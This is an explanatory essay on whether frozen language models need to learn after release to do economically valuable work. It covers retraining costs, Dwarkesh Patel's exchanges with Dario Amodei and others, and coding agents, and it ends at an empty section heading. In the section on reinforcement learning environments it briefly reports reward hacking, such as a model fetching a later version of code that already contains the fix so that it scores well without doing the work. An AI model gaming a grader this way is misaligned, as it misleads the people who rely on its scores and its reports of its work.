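# Do AI Systems Need to Keep Learning After Release to Do Economically Valuable Work?

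## The claim, its terms and a simple cost model

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training, which sets their *weights*, the numbers that store what they have learned. The developer fixes the weights before release, and they don't change until the next version ships. People keep learning after they start a job. A new editor or technician is often only modestly useful at first, but picks up the employer's habits and the customers' tastes, and is worth much more after six months than after one.

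Researchers and AI companies disagree about how much this difference matters commercially. Some expect models that never learn from their own work to take over a large share of today's paid work, if they are trained well enough. Others think workers are valuable mainly because they improve on the job, so fixed models will do tasks but never fill positions. Both sides use the word "learning" for several things, so the terms need to be defined first.

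### How developers train, freeze and release a model

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that controls how strongly one unit affects another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then apply *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of data for a particular use, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries a task and the training process adjusts its weights according to a score.

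After training, the developer freezes the model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) writes the whole cycle as Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy. Customers therefore get a *frozen model*, one whose weights do not change while it is in use, even when a user corrects it or argues with it. S&P Global (2026), the financial data company, describes a common perception that generative AI learns on the job, although most deployed systems do not update their weights in use. If Claude remembers something about a returning user, the product has stored chat information in a separate database and looked it up.

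Developers have good reasons for working this way. Safety evaluators can test a fixed model and know that the same model will ship, so their findings hold until the next version. A model that updated itself on every piece of feedback would also be easy to corrupt, and Transformer adds that even well-meaning users would probably eventually make it forget its original training. Customers also like consistency. Gabe Goodhart, an engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, links trust in current AI to static weights, because something that worked yesterday should work today.

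### Five ways to keep a model up to date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the drawbacks of freezing a model after training with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developer finished training it in January, so it has no information about software libraries released in March or a particular team's conventions, and it repeats a mistake that the team has corrected a hundred times. Its developer and users have several remedies, some much faster than others.

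The slowest is a new release. The developer trains a successor on fresher data, usually with better methods, then tests it and ships it to everyone. Transformer describes this as retraining on everything the old model learned plus the new material, which somewhat overstates the burden. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Forgetting in Language Models* that developers commonly fine-tune an existing model for a new capability, because training from scratch has become prohibitively expensive.

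*Periodic retraining* means updating a model at intervals and testing each new version before it goes into use. CodeBot's developer might gather three months of new code and user feedback, fine-tune the model on it, run the tests again and replace the old version. The training can be cheap. One popular technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the base model and trains an adapter, which consists of small layers of extra weights on top of it. Transformer estimates that each adapter takes up as much memory as one short phone video. LoRA suits small updates better than large changes of skill, however.

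*Notes* are quicker, since nobody has to train anything. The term covers text that a model writes and later sessions read, such as memory files and documentation. CodeBot could keep a file of the team's conventions and consult it each morning. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers a feature that tidies such files between sessions. It reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and stale entries, and writes a new, organised memory, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn from their mistakes*. But a model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic acknowledges in *The components of agent memory* (2026), and people disagree about how far notes can replace changes to the weights.

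A model can also improve within a single session by using material in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. This is called *in-context learning*. If a programmer pastes in the manual for the March library, CodeBot can use the library immediately. Context windows are measured in tokens (pieces of words), and several models now take in one to two million. The improvement disappears when the session ends unless someone or something has written it down. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the prospects for learning in the weights, likens this to a form of amnesia, in which models have vast memory in both their weights and their context but no pathway connects the two.

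The pathway would be *continual learning*, in which a model's weights change lastingly in response to new data after release, without erasing what it learned before. CodeBot's weights would then change whenever a programmer accepted, rejected or corrected a suggestion, and by month six it would be a different model from the one that passed the safety tests. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, did not yet have continual learning at scale.

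*Learning on the job* is a broader term than any of these. It means any lasting improvement at a particular job that comes from doing it, whether the improvement is stored in weights, in notes or in a person's memory. A frozen model with well-kept notes can therefore learn on the job, so showing that workers must learn on the job is not enough to show that a model's weights must change.

The hard part of continual learning is keeping old knowledge. A network spreads what it knows across shared weights, so new training can overwrite the weights that held an earlier ability, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Marek and colleagues trained a very small language model on four tasks in turn (adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000), and its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. The forgetting went away when they had the model generate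 its own examples of the old tasks and mixed these into the new training. However, a model that has already filled its capacity can absorb new material only by giving up old. Most of their models were also tiny, with at most 46 million weights. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 combinations of real models and training methods. They counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another, and they corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far less than earlier research had suggested. But professionals planned those training stages, and a stream of small updates from live users is less controlled.

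### Amodei's claim

The best-known case for frozen models comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In the February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether AI companies could earn trillions of dollars if their models lacked the basic human ability to learn on the job.

Amodei's answer relied on two things that models already have, broad training and in-context learning. Models already have more knowledge than he does of samurai history, baseball and electronics, and he thought that more broad training might make them better than people at everything. He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term." He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and that he would need days or weeks just to read that much. He was unsure whether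 broad training and in-context learning would together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he was more confident that, as things stood, they were "enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue".

He said Anthropic was working on continual learning and that there was a good chance of solving it within one to two years. He mentioned longer context windows as one route, and he regards lengthening them as a matter of engineering. But he thinks most of the economic value can come before any of this is achieved.

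The claim is a forecast by someone who sells frozen models and so has a financial stake in it. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at the beginning of 2026 at about $10 billion, so $1 trillion was still a hundred times higher. Others with less at stake have reached similar conclusions, though their claims differ. Transformer quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that continued scaling will yield something indistinguishable from human learning. It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who holds only that models stuck at roughly their present level, with no continual learning, would still transform society. Mowshowitz's claim is easier to defend because it does not require frozen models to match people at any particular task.

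Patel doubts that AI will change the world much without learning on the job, since so much of an employee's value builds up over months. He also presents the opposing argument fairly in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. There, the optimists concede that models need vastly more examples than people do, but reply that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They add that if six months of an employee's experience can fit into a context window, nobody needs to move it into the weights.

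### The premises, and what happens when one fails

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Buyers pay for output that is *good enough*, meaning at or above the quality at which they will pay for it without wanting it improved.
2. Training brings the model up to that quality before release.
3. The task stays still, or changes slowly enough for new releases and periodic retraining to follow.
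4. The customer can supply, as text, whatever is particular to its own case.

If all four hold, a frozen model can do the work. If one fails, it matters a great deal which.

The first premise is weakest in competitive work, where no fixed level of quality stays good enough once rivals improve. A litigant wants a better argument than the other side's, and a trader wants to be ahead of the market. In such work, learning after release is worth paying for, and it becomes necessary when a competitor has it and new releases come too slowly to close the gap. In much ordinary work, such as sorting invoices, a company gains little from quality beyond getting the task right.

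When the second premise fails, the usual remedy is more training before the next release, and the new version may succeed a few months later. Learning after release is necessary only if developers cannot train the missing skill beforehand. Patel's candidates for such skills include building a business and winning an election, which no one can repeat a thousand times in a simulator.

The third premise is about *drift*, a change in the task or its data that makes a frozen model less accurate over time. Slow drift requires only scheduled retraining. Continual learning becomes necessary when drift is too fast for any retraining schedule the customer can afford, or when retraining on the full record is impractical. For example, Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, describes Bosch machines that generate too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain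 on it repeatedly.

The fourth can fail because there is too much text, or because the knowledge has never been written down. Longer context windows and better notes could plausibly fix the first problem. The second is harder to fix, because an employer who cannot say what she wants can only react to what she gets, but her reactions can still go into a file. This failure therefore shows a need for learning on the job, but it shows a need for continual learning only if the model keeps making the same mistakes however long and well organised the file is.

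### A task, a job and an economy

People often argue about whether learning is "necessary" without saying what it is necessary for. For a single task, the model only has to turn a given input into acceptable output, and the four premises cover this directly. A job is harder because it combines many tasks with the work of choosing among them, noticing when the instructions are wrong, and remembering what happened last time. Even if a model does nineteen of a job's twenty tasks well, the employer may still need a person because the model does the twentieth poorly.

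In the interview with Patel, Amodei similarly distinguishes three claims about software: that a model writes 90% of the lines of code, that it does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, and that demand for engineers falls by 90%. He complains that people mistook his prediction of the first for a prediction of the third.

Whether AI transforms the economy is a third matter, and revenue is a poor proxy for it because the amount of work behind the same revenue depends on the price of a model's output. Patel puts the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion. If customers paid the same for a model's output as for a person's, $2 trillion of revenue would correspond to about 4% of that bill, which frozen models might earn from well-specified tasks without replacing anyone outright. At a tenth of the human price, the same revenue would mean doing work that now costs $20 trillion in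 wages, or about 40% of the total, unless the lower price led customers to order work they would never have bought from people. So Amodei could be right about trillions in revenue while Patel is right about jobs.

### What it costs to keep a frozen model current

The third premise is the easiest one to put into numbers. The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, with invented figures.

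Suppose that a model's quality falls by *d* points a month, that each point is worth *v* dollars a month to the customer, and that retraining costs *K* dollars and restores the starting quality. A customer who retrains every *T* months sees the shortfall climb from zero to *d·T* points and then drop back to zero. On average it is half of *d·T*, which costs *v·d·T*/2 dollars a month. Retraining adds *K/T* dollars a month. The monthly loss is therefore

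*v·d·T*/2 + *K/T*

Long intervals make the first term large and short intervals the second. The derivative with respect to *T* is *v·d*/2 − *K/T*², and setting it to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T** = √(2*K*/(*v·d*))

The loss at that interval is √(2*K·v·d*). With *K* = $50,000 and *v* = $2,000, slow and fast drift compare as follows.

| Drift (*d*) | Cheapest interval (*T**) | Monthly loss | Shortfall just before retraining |
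|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a month | 10 months | $10,000 | 5 points |
| 8 points a month | 2.5 months | $40,000 | 20 points |

If drift is sixteen times as fast, the frozen model costs only four times as much to maintain, because the customer responds by retraining more often. The monthly loss is also the most the customer should pay for a continually learning substitute that does no more than hold quality at its starting level.

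The last column is for a model that starts 10 points above the threshold for good enough performance. Under slow drift, it stays well above the threshold. Under fast drift, the cheapest retraining schedule lets it fall well below. To keep it above the threshold, the customer has to retrain every 1.25 months, at a total loss of $50,000 a month. If the work is worth less than that, periodic retraining still works technically but no longer makes business sense.

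The cost of drift also depends on how many customers share it. If a hundred customers face the same slow change and one developer retrains for all of them, the cheapest retraining interval falls from ten months to one, and the loss per customer falls from $10,000 a month to $1,000. Many customers share the drift when a popular programming language changes, but when one client's taste changes, that client has to pay all of *K*.

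Published work uses the same trade-off in more general form. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining against a "staleness cost", the expected loss from answering today's queries with a model trained on older data. This definition matters for *d* because data can drift in a region that nobody asks about, and a detector that monitors only the data will then trigger retraining that no customer needs. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) likewise adds up performance losses and the cost of each retraining over a series of time steps. It replaces a fixed retraining schedule with a yes-or-no decision at each step.

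The simple formula leaves out sudden change. A new tax rule can make a model wrong overnight, which an average rate of decline doesn't capture. Putting the new rule into the context window may help more than any retraining schedule. The formula also leaves out the time retraining takes. If collecting data, training and testing take a month, every new version is a month out of date when it goes into use. This adds *v·d* to the monthly loss, or $1,000 under slow drift and $16,000 under fast drift, no matter how often the model is retrained.

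The largest omission is improvement. The formula treats the starting quality as a ceiling, so an update can at best restore it. An employee who is better in month six than in month one would have a negative *d*, and the formula leaves out the value of that improvement.

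## A podcast editor and a laboratory slide reader

Patel bases his case that models must learn on the job largely on two examples. In one, he edits his own podcast, and in the other, a biologist decides whether a dot on a slide is a particular kind of cell. Neither task matters much to the economy, but both are specific enough to test his argument on.

### An editor after six months

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, estimates that he has spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) He wanted the models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips worth posting on social media, and sometimes draft an essay with him passage by passage. He rated the models 5 out of 10 on these tasks, even though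 the tasks are short, self-contained, and have text as both input and output, which should suit a language model well.

The score bothered Patel less than not being able to raise it. He grants that a model may start out better than an average person, but a new human editor hears what was wrong with the first attempt and does better on the next. With a model, Patel could only reword the system prompt, the standing instructions it gets at the start of each session, and that produced nothing like the improvement he saw in his staff. His editors became very good by noticing many small things about what the audience likes, what excites Patel, and how to work faster. So he still hired a person to rewrite transcripts, although Claude Opus 4 could technically do it.

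To explain why instructions fall short, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, and Patel thinks people who write prompts are in this teacher's position. He used the comparison again in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

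He was answering two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast earlier in 2025. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, we should expect AI to take over white-collar tasks within five years, because the work is so valuable and data on it is easy enough to collect. He added that this would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model." Douglas agreed. He thought that current algorithms were sufficient, given enough of the right data, and that the cost would be trivial compared with white-collar salaries.

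Patel's essay quotes Bricken but unfortunately stops before the remark about hand-spooning, in which Bricken allows for most of what Patel had observed. Bricken thinks that even if the model doesn't pick up the task by itself, somebody will find it worthwhile to teach the model one task at a time. The disagreement is therefore largely about cost.

Patel estimated that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He thought AI would do many subtasks tolerably well, but companies could not use it as they use employees. He did not derive the figure from anything, nor did Bricken derive his five years. Progress did not stall, so nobody can check either forecast directly. The forecasts also conflict less than they seem to, because Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment.

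### Reading the archive

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when a model could learn on the job the skill that a video editor has after six months. Amodei answered that a capable enough model would use a computer the way a person does. It would watch the earlier interviews, look at the edit history, read what people said about the show on Twitter, ask Patel and his staff questions, and use all of that to do the job. He saw unreliable computer use as one of the main obstacles. He recalled that models had gone from about 15% to 65–70% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, in a year and a quarter.

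Patel replied that solving computer use would not help him. He said models were now perhaps a seven out of ten at choosing clips from a transcript, and he still hired people because he had no way to keep helping a model improve. When he pressed for a date, Amodei's hunch, at about even odds, was one to three years. Patel's own even-odds date for such an editor, given in June 2025, was 2032.

A model that read and asked questions would still be learning on the job, though its weights would not have to change. Amodei therefore concedes that an editor needs to know a great deal about Patel's show, and disputes only how a model has to acquire that knowledge.

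The archive is a good source for some of this knowledge. Comparing each raw recording with its published version reveals hundreds of decisions, and a new human editor would rarely study them all. But the recordings don't show why the editors made each cut. They might have removed a passage because it was dull, because the guest regretted saying it, or because of noise from a passing lorry. The model can ask Patel, though he may not be able to explain his taste any better to a model than to a person.

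Patel could test how much of what an editor learns is in the archive. He could hold back the ten latest episodes, give a model everything before them, and compare its cuts with those his editors made. Because good editors also disagree, a second experienced editor would cut the same ten episodes separately, as a standard for comparison. If the model matched the published cuts about as often as the second editor did, most of what a person learns in six months could be recovered from the archive. If the model did much worse no matter how many old episodes it read, either the archive would lack something important or the model would be failing to extract it.

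Patel's own experience is some evidence that reading helps. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, so he replaces them with his own version. About four paragraphs in, the model starts to make good suggestions. He complains that this understanding is lost when the session ends. But this is in-context learning, so if he saves the exchange and pastes it into the next session, the model has the same information as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, calls the problem a "Skill Issue", meaning that the user could solve it. He proposes nearly the same fix, which is to give the model a curated set of similar exercises at the start.

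Context space is a constraint, but perhaps not a severe one for text. A two-hour interview at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, or about 24,000 tokens, so the raw and edited transcripts together take up about 48,000. Six months of weekly episodes would need about 1.25 million tokens, which fits into the largest current context windows. Video would take up far more. Patel also told Amodei that people find models get worse at considering everything in a very long context. Amodei attributed this to developers training models on shorter contexts than they later offer to customers. Five well-chosen episodes would need only 240,000 tokens and might teach a model nearly as much as the full six months about how Patel likes a transcript to read.

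The saxophone comparison is therefore misleading for transcripts. The students have never played, whereas a model has learned from a great deal of edited prose before it sees Patel's. It is more like a professional saxophonist who joins a new band and gets recordings of its last fifty concerts, with the bandleader's complaints about each. Playing also depends on breath and fingers, which written instructions convey poorly, while transcript editing produces text. Even if a model were like one of the students, Mowshowitz doubts the comparison, because a user can send in the same student in the same mental state as many times as necessary, and give that student tools. Patel's argument is stronger for timing a cut or choosing a camera angle, where a written explanation leaves out much of what an editor sees.

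### Training on the show's own record

Patel had considered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and rejected them as unlike the way people learn. He argued that his editors would never have become good if he had needed to build a special practice environment for every subtask. He could imagine a smarter model that took his general comments, invented its own practice problems and trained on them, but this sounded very hard to him.

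The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. He guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much like a reinforcement learning update. He thought current models were worse than people at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for a good verdict, and that they learned less from each example. He regarded both as differences of degree that developers were already reducing. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and that an AI could run the training itself. Nobody had turned this into an easy product feature.

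His proposal is more convincing for transcripts than for clips or essays, because the training data for transcripts already exists. A show with a hundred two-hour interviews has 1.8 million words of raw transcript, each passage paired with the version an editor approved. For clips, the show has a record of which ones the staff chose and how many people watched them, but a model trained to maximise views might learn to pick the most inflammatory thirty seconds, which Patel might hate. Douglas had warned of something similar in the 2025 interview. He said a user's thumbs-up can be "a pretty terrible reward signal", and that Claude's code suggestion may have been 90% right even when he closes it and pastes in his own version. Essays provide even less to score than clips do.

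It also matters whether an AI can run the training. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes PostTrainBench, a benchmark from researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the research organisation Thoughtful Lab. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, gets ten hours on one high-end chip to improve a model's performance on a set task. The agent must build the whole training pipeline and choose its own data, and it may not train on the test questions. As of March 2026, agents could do this, but not as well as people. That is encouraging for Greenblatt's proposal, but the agent in PostTrainBench starts with a clear objective, whereas for a podcast somebody would first have to define a good clip.

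Greenblatt also argues that something other than learning on the job holds AI back on most useful tasks. His example in mid-2025 was software engineering, where models could not match a person given three hours and usually failed because they were poor agents or got confused. Later progress supports his point. By February 2026, Amodei was telling Patel that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code, and the improvement had come from better models, without continual learning. Patel's rating for clips also rose from five to seven without it, although both scores were offhand and the first covered transcripts and essays as well. Still, Greenblatt shared Patel's doubt, against Bricken, that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress, and he found it plausible that learning was the limiting factor for Patel's particular tasks.

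Mowshowitz adds that Patel compares a cheap tool with people who are expensive to train. Some employees cost more than they bring in for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by Claude, which he finds reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little under half of the learning done on the job. Patel's hundred hours of tinkering is small by comparison. Mowshowitz does not blame him for stopping there, since a better model would soon have made further effort pointless. But if progress stalled, the effort would stay useful and more people would make it. This weakens Patel's 25% estimate, which assumes that progress stalls but judges models by what users get out of them while progress is fast.

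### The biologist's dots

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected powerful AI to take a long time. When the others asked what it would struggle with, she described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (an immune cell that swallows microbes and debris) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning and that "we could easily train for that."

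Patel does not dispute that they could. He objects that a laboratory would need one training pipeline for macrophages as they appear on its own slides, another for its next small task, and so on, and that building them all would cost more than it saved. A new human assistant needs no pipeline, because the biologist can say "that one's just debris, look at the edge", and the assistant will apply the remark to other dots and perhaps to other cells. Patel adds that every worker does a hundred things a day that need judgement and local knowledge, and that these vary by person and by day.

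He accepts that developers can spread the cost of teaching common tools, such as web browsers, over many users. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company.

Both points fit into one formula. Suppose that training costs *F* dollars once, however many laboratories use the result, plus *a* dollars for each laboratory to adapt it to local slides and check it. Each laboratory saves *s* dollars over the useful life of the software. With *N* laboratories, the total gain is *N*(*s* − *a*) − *F*, so the project breaks even at

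*N* = *F*/(*s* − *a*)

If *a* is larger than *s*, no number of customers is enough.

These figures are invented for illustration. A technician spends two hours a week on the dots, fifty weeks a year, at $50 an hour, which costs $5,000 a year. Running and spot-checking the software costs $1,000 a year, and a better general model makes it obsolete after two years. Each laboratory therefore saves $8,000 over the two years.

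| How the laboratory gets its classifier | Shared cost (*F*) | Cost per laboratory (*a*) | Laboratories needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer builds one for a single laboratory | $0 | $20,000 | No number is enough |
| A company builds one that is cheap to adapt | $200,000 | $3,000 | 40 |
| A company builds one that is expensive to adapt | $200,000 | $9,000 | No number is enough |
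| A coding agent builds one for a single laboratory | $0 | $2,000 | 1 |

The argument for building a skill once is that more customers can share *F*, but Patel is concerned with *a*, which customers can't share. The AI researcher at the dinner may therefore be right about macrophages in general, and Patel about a laboratory with unusual slides. Only a few thousand dollars of local work separates the two cases.

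Most of the cost is an engineer's time to write the code, train the classifier and check that it works. Labelling is probably a smaller expense, because at five seconds a dot the biologist could label a thousand in under an hour and a half. Coding agents are becoming able to do the engineer's work. If they can do it reliably for the price in the last row, Patel's objection to a separate pipeline is much weaker for any task that comes up every week.

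The argument is stronger for smaller tasks. Suppose the biologist's assistant works 2,000 hours a year at the same $50 an hour, divided equally among fifty small tasks, so that each task is worth $2,000 a year. Fifty pipelines built by engineers would cost $1 million and replace $100,000 of labour a year. Fifty built by agents would cost $100,000, the same as one year of that labour, but someone would still have to notice each task, define success for it and keep fifty classifiers working. A single assistant does all this without anyone having to list the tasks.

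Some tasks come up only once. Nobody can train a pipeline for such a task, but a person can't improve at it through repetition either. The assistant manages because she generalises from other experience and from a sentence or two of explanation. For these tasks, Patel's argument suggests that a model needs to learn from very few examples, but not to remember them afterwards. The researcher could give a frozen model that accepts images twenty labelled dots in its context window and ask about the twenty-first. Neither the researcher nor Patel mentions this option, though it is the easiest to try. If it works, *a* falls to the few minutes it takes to choose the examples.

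### What developers pay to teach a task

Training a slide classifier takes only labelled pictures, but training a model to do office work usually takes a reinforcement learning *environment*. This is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program, together with tasks for the model to attempt and a grader that scores the attempts. Selling these environments has become a considerable business, so the invented prices can be compared with real ones.

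Barber and Denain gathered these prices for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group, from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. Most put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases it can reach $20,000. A high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging app Slack can cost around $300,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, that OpenAI bought hundreds of them, and that developers reuse them for later models.

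The price reflects how hard it is to write a good task. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that their chief worry was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. A task must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never completes. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start.

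Computing time is an additional cost. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, averaging 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. The three work for Mechanize, which builds environments, and they use the figure to argue that developers should pay more for each task. They also value computing time at the price customers pay, which may be well above the developer's own cost. For one customer doing a single training run, the relevant figure is $480 per task.

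If Patel commissioned a hundred tasks for his show, they would cost $20,000 to $200,000 to write and another $48,000 to train on, for a total of $68,000 to $248,000. A company that sold the resulting model to 10,000 podcasts would need to recover only $7 to $25 from each. These are prices for long, difficult tasks, and Patel's archive of edited transcripts would make some of his far cheaper. Even so, the total helps explain why he kept his editors, and the cost per customer helps explain why Bricken and Douglas, who work for a company that spreads its costs over millions of users, thought hand-spooning affordable. Barber and Denain also report that even AI developers pay four to five times as much for an environment if the seller agrees not to sell it to anyone else.

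Patel also argues from this market that if developers expected their models to learn on the job soon, they would not be paying to teach them Excel and PowerPoint in advance. When he raised this in February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was not trying to cover every skill. He compared the present stage to the early GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had specifically taught it. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, roughly performing a linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks to make models generalise in the same way.

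If he is right, adding up the cost of training for each task overstates the total, because most tasks would never need their own training. The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from work that a program can check to work that it can't. But one founder told Barber and Denain that skills from maths tasks, which are easy to produce, don't transfer as well to other work. Patel's inference is also weakened by the fact that a company may well pay to teach Excel now even if it expects its models to learn such things for themselves in two years.

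### Specialising in layers

A model can be specialized for a group of any size between one laboratory and everyone. A legal technology company could fine-tune a general model for legal work, then fine-tune the result for each country's law, and a large firm could fine-tune it again for its own documents and habits. Each round of fine-tuning serves fewer customers than the one before, but also has to teach the model less.

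This stops working when a firm is too small. Suppose the legal layer costs $10 million and serves a million lawyers, a country's layer costs $1 million and serves 50,000, and a firm's layer costs $50,000 and serves 500. The three layers cost $10, $20 and $100 per lawyer, which is trivial next to a lawyer's salary. But a firm of five would pay $10,000 per lawyer for the last layer, so it would do better to buy the first two and put its precedents into the context window.

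The technology for specialising a model to a task mostly exists. Baseten (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure, calls continual learning for this purpose "essentially solved", because businesses already collect the data and can retrain if the task changes. Baseten has an interest in saying so, but it also considers a model that acts as an employee a much harder problem than one that summarises documents.

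Layers also need maintenance. An adapter trained for one base model generally does not work with its successor, so the firm has to retrain its layer or stay with the old model. While general models improve quickly, many firms will sensibly wait for the next one. If that progress stalled, they would have more reason to train their own layers. In the slide example, a better model replaced the software after two years. If no better model came and the laboratory kept preparing its slides in the same way, the $20,000 pipeline would pay for itself in five years. Bricken's forecast assumed a stall, which is the situation where teaching tasks one at a time makes the most sense.

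Automation also doesn't have to reach every niche to change the economy. Someone could train a model to edit podcasts in general, and most shows might find it good enough, even if Patel did not. Mowshowitz thinks Patel is a 99th-percentile performer and that most hours of white-collar work are much less particular than his. Patel's experience may therefore be a poor guide to average office work.

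Patel's partial answer is that a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work comes from the best people, in part because one weak contributor can spoil a whole project. If so, a model that matches the median worker would be worth less than the number of median workers suggests. That is a good reason to doubt revenue forecasts that simply count jobs, but a weaker reason to think that weights must change after release, since better training before release could also produce a better editor.

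Another passage in the same essay makes his position harder to defend. Patel expects diminishing returns once AI consultants can learn from their work. The first thousand would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing the others had missed. If so, much of what a consultant learns on the job is common to the whole occupation, and a developer could collect it from a few thousand cases and put it into the next release. Other consultants can't supply knowledge about a particular client, so that client's model has to get it from documents, questions or some form of training of its own.

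## Coding agents that read the whole codebase

Programmers write down more of what they know than most workers do. They keep each project in a *repository*, which holds the code and a record of every past change, including who made it and usually a short description. Most serious projects also have tests, small programs that check whether the software does what it should. A model that has never seen the project can look up much of what a new employee would spend months absorbing, so a frozen model has its best chance of doing a whole job in software.

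### How an agent starts on an unfamiliar project

The first AI coding tools only suggested how to finish the line a programmer was typing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) dates the next step to early 2025, when several tools became agents that could search a codebase, edit many files, run the code and revise their own work.

Suppose an online shop charges some customers a cent too much. The agent searches the files for words such as "round" and "total", opens the function that adds up an invoice, and looks for other code that uses it. It reads the tests to learn what the function should do, and the version history to see when the rounding last changed. Then it writes a new test that reproduces the wrong charge, edits the function and runs all the tests. If the edit breaks the refund page, the agent uses the error message to find the line that failed and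 tries again. By the end of the session it has learned how refunds depend on rounding, but only in context, so it will have to work this out again in a later session unless it leaves a note.

A developer may watch all this and approve each step. With more autonomous agents, the developer assigns the task and later returns to a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before merging them into the main version.

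Coding agents rarely read a whole codebase at once. At roughly ten tokens a line, a codebase of half a million lines is about five million tokens, which is too many for even the largest context windows. The agent therefore depends on searching well. Search works for finding where the code handles refunds, but it works less well for finding a warning in a three-year-old change description, because the agent won't search for a warning unless something suggests there is one.

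### What a repository knows and what it leaves out

In the February 2026 interview, Amodei told Patel that he did not think people would blame coding agents' remaining limitations on their inability to learn on the job. He said the model's unfamiliarity with the codebase is "not high up on the list" of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Patel answered that code is a special case because the codebase works as an external memory, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. He thought this was why coding had progressed so fast. Amodei took the point as a concession. He argued that if reading the codebase gives the model everything a person needed to learn on the job, then the model has done in its context window what takes a new engineer six months.

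Amodei and Patel can both be right. Amodei's reply shows that a job can seem to require months of learning when it actually requires access to the right files. But Patel is right that the example doesn't apply to every job, since a podcast editor's knowledge of the audience isn't recorded the way code is. They disagree mainly about how many jobs resemble programming.

Amodei's evidence is weaker than his argument, though. Users complain about what they notice, and a developer who sees an agent break an unwritten rule will probably report that the agent was careless, not that it lacked a year's experience working there.

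Repositories are also incomplete, because they record much less about the options people rejected than about the ones they chose. An experienced engineer might remember that the team tried a faster database in 2023 and gave up because it corrupted one large customer's records. If nobody merged the attempt, the repository may contain no trace of it, and an agent could propose the same database again.

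### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

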